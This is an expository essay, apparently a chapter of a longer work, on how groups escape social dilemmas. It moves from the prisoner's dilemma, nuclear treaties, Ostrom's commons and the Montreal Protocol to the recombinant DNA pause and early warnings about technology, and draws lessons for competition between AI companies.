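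### The prisoner's dilemma at RAND

The game that people now use to explain this failure came from a test of John Nash's new theory of equilibrium, not from a study of arms races. The test was the work of Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force. Roth (1993) explains in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* that they chose a game in which equilibrium play earns much less than cooperation, because this made a hard test. In January 1950 two players played it 100 times in a row for payoffs in cents, communicating only through their moves.

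| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | First gets ½, second gets 1 | First gets −1, second gets 2 |
| First player defects | First gets 1, second gets −1 | First gets 0, second gets ½ |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both had defected every time, the first player would have earned nothing and the second 50 cents. If both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar, respectively. They actually earned 40 and 65 cents.

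The players were the economist Armen Alchian and a mathematician. According to a story reprinted by Econlib (2013), the mathematician tried to cooperate first and Alchian was slow to reciprocate. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and his opponent 78. Together with the earnings, these counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14. Alchian defected alone 18 times, partly because he resented the mathematician's larger payoff. The mathematician, who called him "a shady character" in his notes, usually retaliated on the next move. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100, when neither could retaliate any more.

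Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against Nash's theory. Nash objected that they had run one long game rather than a hundred short ones, and that in a long game a player can promise to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect from then on. If neither player knows when the game will end, two players using this strategy are in equilibrium while cooperating. He proposed changing partners between rounds and hiding earlier moves, which he expected to give quite different results. The experiment had used only one pair of players, too few to settle the argument. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found that other experimenters were reporting little cooperation even in repeated games, and attributed the conflicting results to differences in technique.

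Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, supplied the story of the two prisoners and the name. The experiment gives limited support to the gloomy conclusions people later drew from it. Alchian and his opponent faced a textbook prisoner's dilemma and cooperated most of the time. But they saw each other's move right after each round, and a betrayal cost them only a cent or two, while a government that fears a surprise nuclear attack may not get a chance to respond to one.

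### Von Neumann's case against prohibition

John von Neumann, the founder of game theory, had advised RAND and helped build the atomic bomb, and by 1955 he was a US Atomic Energy Commissioner. That June he published *Can We Survive Technology?* in *Fortune* magazine. He argued, without using payoff tables, that technology now operated on a scale too large for the planet. Earlier inventions had also increased the scale on which people acted, but there had always been room to expand. Now a nuclear war would affect everyone, and he expected that within decades people would be able to alter the climate deliberately, which could tie nations' interests together even more thoroughly than nuclear weapons had.

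He considered a ban on dangerous technologies and gave several reasons why it would fail. The same techniques do good and harm, and the two are so entangled that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments had tried to separate secret military science from open science, but had never succeeded for more than about five years. He thought any division of research into useful and harmful subjects would dissolve within a decade. He also believed that a ban on invention would go against everything the industrial age valued, and that people would accept one only after the disasters it was meant to prevent. That left day-to-day judgment, exercised with patience and flexibility, and new political institutions, which he did not describe.

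The Acheson–Lilienthal report supports von Neumann's first point. Its proposals relied partly on "denaturing", which meant treating nuclear fuel so that it would run a power station but not readily make a bomb. Other scientists objected almost immediately, and Zaidi and Dafoe say the method has never worked out. Von Neumann's argument is weaker against a ban on particular acts, such as exploding a bomb in the open air, because such a ban does not require anyone to separate useful science from harmful science.

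### Which game was it?

The American and Soviet governments made several kinds of decision during the nuclear arms race, though people often describe it as a single prisoner's dilemma. When they confronted each other over Cuba in October 1962, each wanted the other to back down, and war was the worst outcome for both. This was a game of chicken, to which Bertrand Russell had compared nuclear brinkmanship in 1959. A decision to build another hundred missiles is different, because nobody dies if both sides build them.

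The fear of surprise attack is a different problem, which Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, treats as "a study in mutual distrust". In his example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. A fight can start without either wanting one, so the remedy is to make it obvious that neither can gain by shooting first. Missiles hidden in submarines help because an attacker cannot destroy them all.

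Whether building missiles was a prisoner's dilemma depends on what each government would have done if it had known the other was holding back. The "missile gap" came close to testing this. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. Satellite photographs then showed that the gap did not exist. In September 1961 a new estimate put Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and the United States was well ahead.

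The Kennedy administration had known since 1961 that the Soviet missile force was small, but it kept building, and the United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw the build-up, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. If he was right, the build-up was largely a mistake about what the Soviet Union would do next. But Congress and the Air Force had wanted even more missiles.

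The psychologist Scott Plous gave the misperception view an exact form in *The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (1993). In a perceptual dilemma, both sides like mutual disarmament best and fear disarming alone, but each believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed. Both then arm, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. They would need good evidence of each other's preferences, rather than penalties for arming. That evidence is hard to get, because a government that wanted to be the only one armed would also say it preferred mutual disarmament.

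American analysts sometimes underestimated the Soviet Union, too. Its first bomb test, in 1949, surprised most of them. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, questioned the common view that exaggerated fears were driving an arms spiral. He compared American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed and found them mostly too low. American spending on strategic weapons had meanwhile fallen. His figures are a good reason to check forecasts and budgets before calling a rivalry an arms race, though they don't show that the two countries were indifferent to each other.

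### What the treaties of 1963 and 1968 achieved

The first agreements between the nuclear powers were much narrower than Baruch's plan. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth had alarmed the public. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had wanted to ban all tests, but could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's soil to tell underground tests from earthquakes. So they left out underground tests and banned the ones that each could detect from outside. The treaty dealt with the fallout, which was an externality, but did little to slow the arms race, because testing continued underground and France and China did not sign.

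Countries without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection, in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise by the nuclear states to negotiate disarmament. Many of these countries feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted their own, so inspection could give them the assurance they needed, as in a stag hunt, that others were cooperating too. The United States and the Soviet Union needed little trust in each other, since neither wanted more nuclear states. In 1963 Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. However, the treaty set no limit on the two largest arsenals, and the Soviet one kept growing until the 1980s.

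Both treaties worked where cheating was visible or where the parties already wanted much the same thing. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the period for lessons about AI, doubt that these conditions carry over. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test and governments can control uranium, while private companies develop AI and the barriers to entry are lower. A country that can retaliate against any attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Some differences do favour agreement now. For example, they judge today's great powers to be less opposed than Truman's America and Stalin's Soviet Union were. They also caution that the nuclear case is only one example, and that a different leader or accident might have changed its outcome.

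In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre objects to the comparison with an arms race. He points out that scholars use the term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow abnormally fast in response to each other, and argues that military spending on AI did not fit this definition. He did worry about a different kind of race, in which armed forces deploy AI systems before testing them properly because they fear an adversary will do so first.

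## How groups escape social dilemmas: theory and evidence from 1965 onward

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that people in a large group won't act together to pursue a common interest, even if all of them are rational and agree on what the group needs. Most social scientists at the time assumed that they would, much as one person pursues his own interest. Olson's argument explains why three hundred governments would have found it much harder to negotiate the test ban of 1963 than the three that did.

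### Olson on large and small groups

Olson defines a good as collective if the group cannot feasibly keep any member from enjoying it once one member does. A member who contributes bears the full cost of his contribution but gets only his share of the benefit. In a group of thousands that share is tiny, and nobody notices if he stops contributing. He therefore does better as a free rider, who enjoys the good without contributing to it. Olson tested this on the state. Although states can appeal to patriotism as well as self-interest, no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions.

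Small groups can do better, because one member may benefit enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. If the good is worth V to the whole group and costs C, a member who gets a fraction F of the benefit gains by paying for it alone when FV is greater than C. If V is 100 and C is 20, anyone with more than a fifth of the benefit will do it. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". A "latent" group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. It needs "selective incentives", meaning penalties for members who don't contribute or rewards that only contributors receive. In groups between these extremes, members notice what the others do, but none would pay for the whole good. Olson thought theory could not predict whether these groups would succeed.

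Even a privileged group usually ends up with too little of the good. Its largest member stops paying once it would no longer gain from spending more, and by then the smaller members have enough without paying anything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it might explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO.

Some of his evidence that small groups have an advantage was weak. In one large bank, subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14, but the bank may have given decisions to small committees. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) later separated the effect of group size from the effect of each member's share. When they kept each person's return from a contribution the same, groups of 40 and 100 contributed at least as much as groups of 4 and 10. Large size seems to hurt cooperation mainly because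 it usually reduces each member's share and hides free riders.

Olson also saw that if rival firms agree to sell less to keep the price up, a firm outside the agreement can sell more at that price, and the others lose whatever it gains. Such a pact usually needs every firm, so any one of them can hold out for better terms. But the same firms can lobby successfully for a tariff without unanimity. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would be like the pact to sell less, because a company that stayed out could take the others' customers. A campaign for a law that binds them all would not need every company's support.

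### Hardin's pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) gave the problem its best-known image. Garrett Hardin was a biologist worried about population growth, but he began with the nuclear arms race. He quoted two American defence scientists, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had concluded that more military power was bringing both sides less security and that this dilemma had "no technical solution".

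Hardin then described a pasture open to all, where each herdsman considers adding one more animal. The owner keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. With ten herdsmen, he gains about 1 and loses 0.1. He adds the animal, and then another, and every other herdsman does the same until the pasture is ruined.

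Hardin's figures need a correction, however. If each extra animal did exactly 1 unit of damage, ten herdsmen who each added one would each gain 1 and lose 1, and so break even. A tragedy occurs only if each animal does more damage than it is worth, just as each defection in Dawes's game harms the group more than it benefits the defector, so crowding alone does not prove that there is a dilemma.

Hardin offered two remedies. People can turn a resource into private property if it can be divided. Nobody can fence the air, so he wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper for a factory to treat its waste than to dump it. He thought appeals to conscience would fail because they reward people without a conscience. He called his alternative "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". A parking meter is a mild example because it lets drivers stay as long as they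 like but makes them pay.

### Ostrom's villages and fisheries

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected that people had treated Hardin's two remedies as the only ones. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she showed that both could fail and described communities that had managed for centuries without either.

Her version of the pasture has two herders. They get 10 each if both limit their herds and 0 each if neither does. If only one overgrazes, he gets 11 and the other gets −1. A regulator who fines every overgrazer 2, and never makes a mistake, solves the problem. A less accurate regulator judges each herder correctly with probability p, and otherwise fines the innocent or lets off the guilty. If the other herder shows restraint, restraint is then worth 10 − 2(1 − p) and overgrazing is worth 11 − 2p. Restraint is the better choice only if p is above 75 percent. At 70 percent both herders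 overgraze and often pay fines, so they are worse off than with no regulator. Splitting the pasture between them is also risky, because rain may fall on only one half and leave the other herder with no grass.

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, were competing for the best fishing spots, sometimes violently. They spent more than a decade working out a system in which they list the usable spots and draw lots for them each September. Every day until January each boat moves one spot east, and after that each moves west, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. Enforcing the system takes almost no effort, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will arrive early and defend it.

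The Swiss village of Törbel has a rule from 1517 that no citizen may send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he can feed over the winter. The official who enforces it keeps half the fines. Checking is easy because someone has to count the cows anyway, to work out each family's share of the cheese. In some Japanese villages, hired "detectives" patrolled the common forests on horseback. They might settle a first offence for some cash and sake, but the village charged serious or repeated offenders much more.

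Ostrom compared such cases with failures and drew out eight features that the lasting institutions tended to share:

1. Clear boundaries define the resource and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most users can help to change the rules.
4. Users, or monitors who answer to them, watch the resource and each other.
5. Penalties start low and rise with repeated offences.
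6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. In large systems, local groups work within wider ones.

Michael Cox and two colleagues later reviewed about 100 studies of these principles, and about two thirds supported them. The cases show that a commons does not have to go to the state or to private owners, but they do not refute Hardin's reasoning about a pasture with no rules. Törbel's fines are a good example of what he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon." In 1998 he conceded that he should have written about an "unmanaged" commons.

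Ostrom was careful about how widely her findings applied. She chose her cases for clarity, not at random. The groups had between 50 and 15,000 members, and each used a renewable resource within one country. She left out cases in which users could do major harm to outsiders, which matters for AI because much of the risk may fall on people outside the companies.

### Experiments on punishment and talk

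In laboratory experiments, researchers can change one rule at a time to see which rules make people cooperate. Villages differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show this. Experiments can also directly test Olson's prediction that self-interested people in a large group will contribute nothing. Ostrom noted that this prediction became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 money units per round and could keep them or contribute to a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so it cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. If all four contributed everything, each would end the round with 32 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. The groups changed every round so that no two students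 met twice.

In half of the rounds, students could also pay 1 unit to take 3 away from another member after seeing what everyone had contributed. Punishers could not benefit later, because they would never meet the same person again, but 84 percent of the students punished at least once. About three quarters of the students contributed 5 units or less in the last round without punishment, while more than three quarters contributed at least 15 in the last round with it.

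Punishment can cost groups more than they gain from it. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) found that it left groups no better off over 10 rounds but clearly better off over 50, once the threat alone was usually enough to keep people contributing. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game in 16 cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished generous contributors, and cooperation rose little or not at all.

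Talking takes fewer resources and works surprisingly well. In *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995), David Sally combined more than 100 experiments and found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by about 45 percentage points in games played once and 40 in repeated games. Standard theory predicts no effect, because a player in a social dilemma gains by promising to cooperate and then defecting.

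Ostrom, working with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, tested talk and fines together. Eight players divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that returned less per token as they put more into it. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Theory predicted 64, and players who could not talk put in even more. When players could fine each other but not talk, they used fines so heavily that the cost cancelled much of the gain. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the maximum after paying the fines.

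Rules from outside did less well in Colombia. Juan-Camilo Cardenas and colleagues (2000) ran a similar game with villagers who depended on local forests. In five villages, they let the players talk. In five others, they announced a limit on use, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, and those players took more from the forest than the ones who could talk. Weak inspection may explain this better than the fact that the rule came from outside. Nearly all these experiments involved modest sums and people in the same room, so they are poor evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

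### Repeated play

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied cooperation between players who can neither talk nor sign contracts. Around 1980 he invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. The simplest of the 14 entries, tit-for-tat, won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries. Tit-for-tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first.

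Tit-for-tat won without outscoring any opponent in their match, since it never defects first and can at best tie. Its high total came from long runs of cooperation with other programs. But this works only if the players are likely to meet again. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects and then makes peace gets 5 in the first round and 0 in the second, while one who cooperates gets 3 in each. If the chance of a second round is w, and that round's points are weighted by w, defection earns 5 and cooperation earns 3 + 3w. Cooperation is at least as good only if w is two thirds or more.

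A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare newcomer can displace it. Boyd and Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that when the future matters enough, no strategy without an element of chance, including tit-for-tat, is stable in this sense. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) therefore overstates the tournaments' result when it summarises them as showing that repeated play converges on tit-for-tat as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Tit-for-tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two such players misreads a single move, they can keep punishing each other in turn. With more than two players, anyone who stops cooperating to punish a defector also hurts everyone who is still cooperating.

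### The Montreal Protocol and the climate

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. Ozone depletion looked like a social dilemma among nearly 200 countries, since each country's emissions harm all the others. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains how the treaty changed what each country stood to gain.

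Some countries hardly faced a dilemma. Barrett cites a US government estimate that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would still have gained about $1.4 trillion if it had made the cuts alone, so the world was what Olson called a privileged group.

Countries outside the protocol could still have benefited from its members' cuts, and factories could have moved to them. The protocol therefore banned members from trading in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Such a ban costs an outsider little while membership is small, but once most of its trading partners have joined, staying out costs more than joining. Barrett argues that this turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each country wants to do what most others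 do. The treaty took effect only after countries with two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so the first to join did not risk acting alone. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, a fund to cover their costs.

DuPont also had a commercial reason to support a limit on CFCs. It made about a quarter of the world's supply and was well placed to develop substitutes, but these cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal. A limit on all producers could create a market for substitutes, which DuPont could not have done by cutting only its own production. The company came out in favour of such a limit in 1986. Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

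Climate agreements have had few of these advantages. Almost every business burns fossil fuels or buys from one that does, and for many years the substitutes were expensive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an estimate in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later estimates of climate damage are much higher, but each country still receives only a fraction of the benefit from its own cuts. Kyoto had no trade restrictions. Barrett doubts that Montreal's would have worked there, because making almost any product releases carbon and a ban would have hurt the members badly. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets countries set their own targets, and the United States has left it twice.

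### Conditions for cooperation

Five conditions recur in these cases. Cooperation is more likely when the parties are few, can see what the others do, expect to keep dealing with each other, can punish cheating without losing too much themselves, and agree about the harm. Groups sometimes cooperate when one of these conditions is missing. The Montreal Protocol had far more parties than Olson's theory says can easily cooperate, but only a few made most of the CFCs.

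An AI race between companies plausibly has two of the five factors and part of a third. Few companies build the most capable models, and they compete again with every release. They can examine what their rivals sell, but not the training runs and unreleased models where the most important decisions may be made. Punishing defection is harder, because a company that responds to a rival's defection by racing too increases the danger for everyone. Governments could do more, for instance by denying advanced chips to companies or countries that refuse to join an agreement, which would resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. There is also no agreement on the harm, since no estimate of the risk from AI is as widely accepted as the ozone estimates eventually were. Companies that want to keep selling AI have no obvious substitute to switch to. Amanda Askell and colleagues later proposed five factors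 of their own for AI companies.

Repeated dealings may also help less than they seem to. Tit-for-tat works only when there is a good chance of another round, and a company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear retaliation. If a model causes an irreversible catastrophe, there is no later round in which to punish whoever built it. Fear of that catastrophe could still restrain a company, but it would have to outweigh the expected gain from winning from the start. The fishers of Alanya needed more than ten years of trial and error to find rules that worked, and they had time to learn because a bad season did not destroy the fishery.

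## Warnings about biotechnology and technology in general, 1969 to 2013

The fishers of Alanya learned by trial and error, which is also how most societies had dealt with new technology. In 1969 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, recommended studying the effects of technologies in advance. The panel thought people presume that a technology is harmless because no institution has the job of making the strongest case against it. Three years later Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment, so the government now funded warnings about technology. But Winner points out that the panel also repeatedly insisted it did not want to "curb or restrain" technology.

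### The recombinant DNA pause

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces to make recombinant DNA. They often put it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. They used the bacterium *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, but dropped the plan after colleagues objected. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of experiment. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. He had given up a possible discovery to avoid a danger that was about to arise anyway.

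In April 1974 Berg met other leading researchers at MIT, and in July he and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

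Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that all of them observed the moratorium, which it calls the first in the history of science. That description seems fair, since the physicists who withheld their fission papers in 1940 had kept experimenting. But nobody inspected the laboratories, and the pause covered only part of the field. Berg thought "moratorium" was too strong a word, as he explains in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*.

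In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that they agreed most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
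| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

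They continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins. They also planned to breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and agreed to give them to any researcher who wanted them. Biologists then gave up less by cooperating, because with a safe bacterium they could do more experiments without breaking the rules.

Several things made the pause easier to keep than Szilard's secrecy plan of 1939. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and others depended on them for plasmids. The best-known researchers in the field had signed the letter, so their rivals could see that they were giving up experiments too. Public agencies paid for most of the work and could stop funding anyone who ignored the rules. Researchers lost little by pausing for a few months, and Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that the techniques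 still had no practical application. The danger would also have reached laboratory workers first, so they had a selfish reason to be careful. Most of these conditions were missing when an open letter in 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause.

It is hard to tell whether the biologists were in a prisoner's dilemma that their funders solved or a stag hunt that the letter solved. Later events suggest that trust alone would not have lasted. In 1976 NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules for its grant holders, the same year investors and scientists founded the biotechnology company Genentech. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing with a Harvard team to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet approved. They later destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. NIH's rules did not bind private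 companies, although many promised to follow them.

Nobody has shown that a recombinant bacterium from a laboratory caused a disease outbreak. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, came to regret signing the 1974 letter and thought the alarm had been baseless. The precautions may have helped, but NIH relaxed its rules step by step from the late 1970s and the feared outbreaks still did not come. So the signers probably overestimated the danger of most of the experiments. They may still have been right to pause, since they had almost no data in 1974 and the pause gave them time to get some. Experiments with the deadliest germs remained under tight control, so the lack of outbreaks doesn't show that those experiments would have been safe without it.

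### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The biologists at Asilomar acted before they had evidence of harm. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why acting that early is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". This is often called the Collingridge dilemma.

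Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harm is obvious, but people have built their cities and jobs around cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that a technology gradually gains groups with an interest in keeping it, who obstruct later attempts to control it.

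Collingridge did not think better forecasting would help much. He wanted people to make "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. For instance, a country that builds many small power stations can change its plans more easily than one that builds a few huge ones. Asilomar was a fairly good example, because the scientists set strict rules first and expected to revise them.

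Flexibility costs money, however, and Croy argues that Collingridge gave no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy concludes that people need at least rough predictions, and that they can often make them, since most technologies are neither completely new nor completely familiar. But some warning signs are visible without forecasting the harm. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the ones Collingridge used: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

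The dilemma of control is a problem of timing and knowledge rather than a social dilemma, since even a single government with no rivals would face it. But competition makes it worse. Suppose two firms are about to launch a product that has a 10 percent chance of doing 100 units of damage, which they would share equally. If both delay the launch to run tests, each pays 2 and they discover any problem in time. If either launches now, the product becomes too entrenched to withdraw. A single owner of both firms would delay, paying 4 to avoid an expected loss of 10. But suppose a firm that launches alone also takes customers worth 4 from the other.

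| | B delays | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A gets −2, B gets −2 | A gets −11, B gets −1 |
| A launches | A gets −1, B gets −11 | A gets −5, B gets −5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither firm runs the tests and both lose 5 instead of 2. If the customers were worth less than 3, it would be a stag hunt.

Ignorance also makes it harder to escape a social dilemma. When a technology is new, the parties can disagree about the danger because nobody has evidence. By the time they have evidence, they may have invested so much that they are in deadlock. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge saw competition between firms or countries as an obstacle to control. He thought rivals tend to perfect the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

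### Winner and Jonas

Winner's book *Autonomous Technology* appeared three years before Collingridge's. Ellul had described technique as growing by its own logic, but Winner preferred the term "technological drift", in which people choose each innovation but not the combined result. He drew on the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland who replaced skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles in the 1960s. Roundups became much faster, but the herds shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant reindeer. Many families could not afford the machines and gave up herding, and a fairly equal society became unequal.

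This looks like a social dilemma, because once most herders had snowmobiles the reindeer ran wild, and a family could hardly go back to the old methods alone. But some families benefited from the change and might have refused a general return to skis. Those who lost could not have organised against the snowmobile beforehand, because they did not know they would lose. Winner thought this was a common weakness of democratic politics, which relies on people to defend their own interests.

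He also described a "technological imperative", the idea that a technology works only if people supply everything else it needs. A society that adopts cars must also provide roads, fuel and repair shops. This is partly why a technology is so expensive to reverse in Collingridge's late stage. Winner's imperative applies even if nobody is competing.

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, that modern technology can threaten the survival of humanity. He concluded that when so much is at stake and forecasts differ, people should give priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis" (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). Jonas thought fear was useful because people often learn what they value only when they see it threatened.

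Jonas's rule is stricter than the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act against a serious risk before scientists have proved it. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains that precautionary measures are provisional and that officials adjust them as they learn more. Jonas believed that some of the uncertainty would never go away, and he considered the mere possibility of the worst case, however improbable, enough reason to act.

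The rule gives no clear answer when both choices could end in catastrophe. Rotblat could imagine one disaster if the Allies built an atomic bomb and another if only Hitler did. Anyone who fears a reckless rival can use Jonas's reasoning to justify racing. The rule works better for harm to future generations, Jonas's main concern. They cannot bargain with the living, so he appealed to duty. He also doubted that democracies would accept the necessary sacrifices, and critics accused him of favouring an ecological dictatorship. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, replies that Jonas's remarks about tyranny were meant to warn people to change while they could still do so freely.

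### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, put more emphasis on competition in his warning. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect. A bomb explodes once, but these technologies might produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep spreading.

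Joy also thought the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Building an atomic bomb takes rare materials and large plants, but the new technologies might require little more than knowledge, so small groups could use them. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed nuclear weapons, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit and under pressure from competitors. Each step would be useful and would sell, so something catastrophic could be built without anyone deciding to build it.

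Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He wanted inspections like those in arms control, extended to private companies, and an oath for scientists and engineers. His precedent was the American decision of 1969 to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. As he explained it, such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so by developing them the United States would have been creating threats to itself. If so, the United States faced no dilemma, because it was better off stopping regardless of what other countries did. The Soviet Union evidently saw its own interests differently. It signed the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons but provided for no inspections, and secretly expanded its programme.

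If small private groups can build these technologies from knowledge alone, the ban Joy proposes is more necessary but also much harder to enforce. The parties would form what Olson called a latent group, so large that no one would notice one more defector. Joy's proposal is more practical earlier, when only a few well-funded companies can do the work.

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid objected that Joy had left society out of his forecast. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* recalls that in the 1950s enthusiasts promised a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse, but neither happened. *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) agreed that self-replicating technologies were a serious challenge, but said "tunnel vision" made the path towards them look unavoidable. Brown and Duguid argued that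 forecasters project a technology forward and forget that people will react to it. Genetically modified food, for example, had seemed unstoppable until European shoppers and campaigners resisted it.

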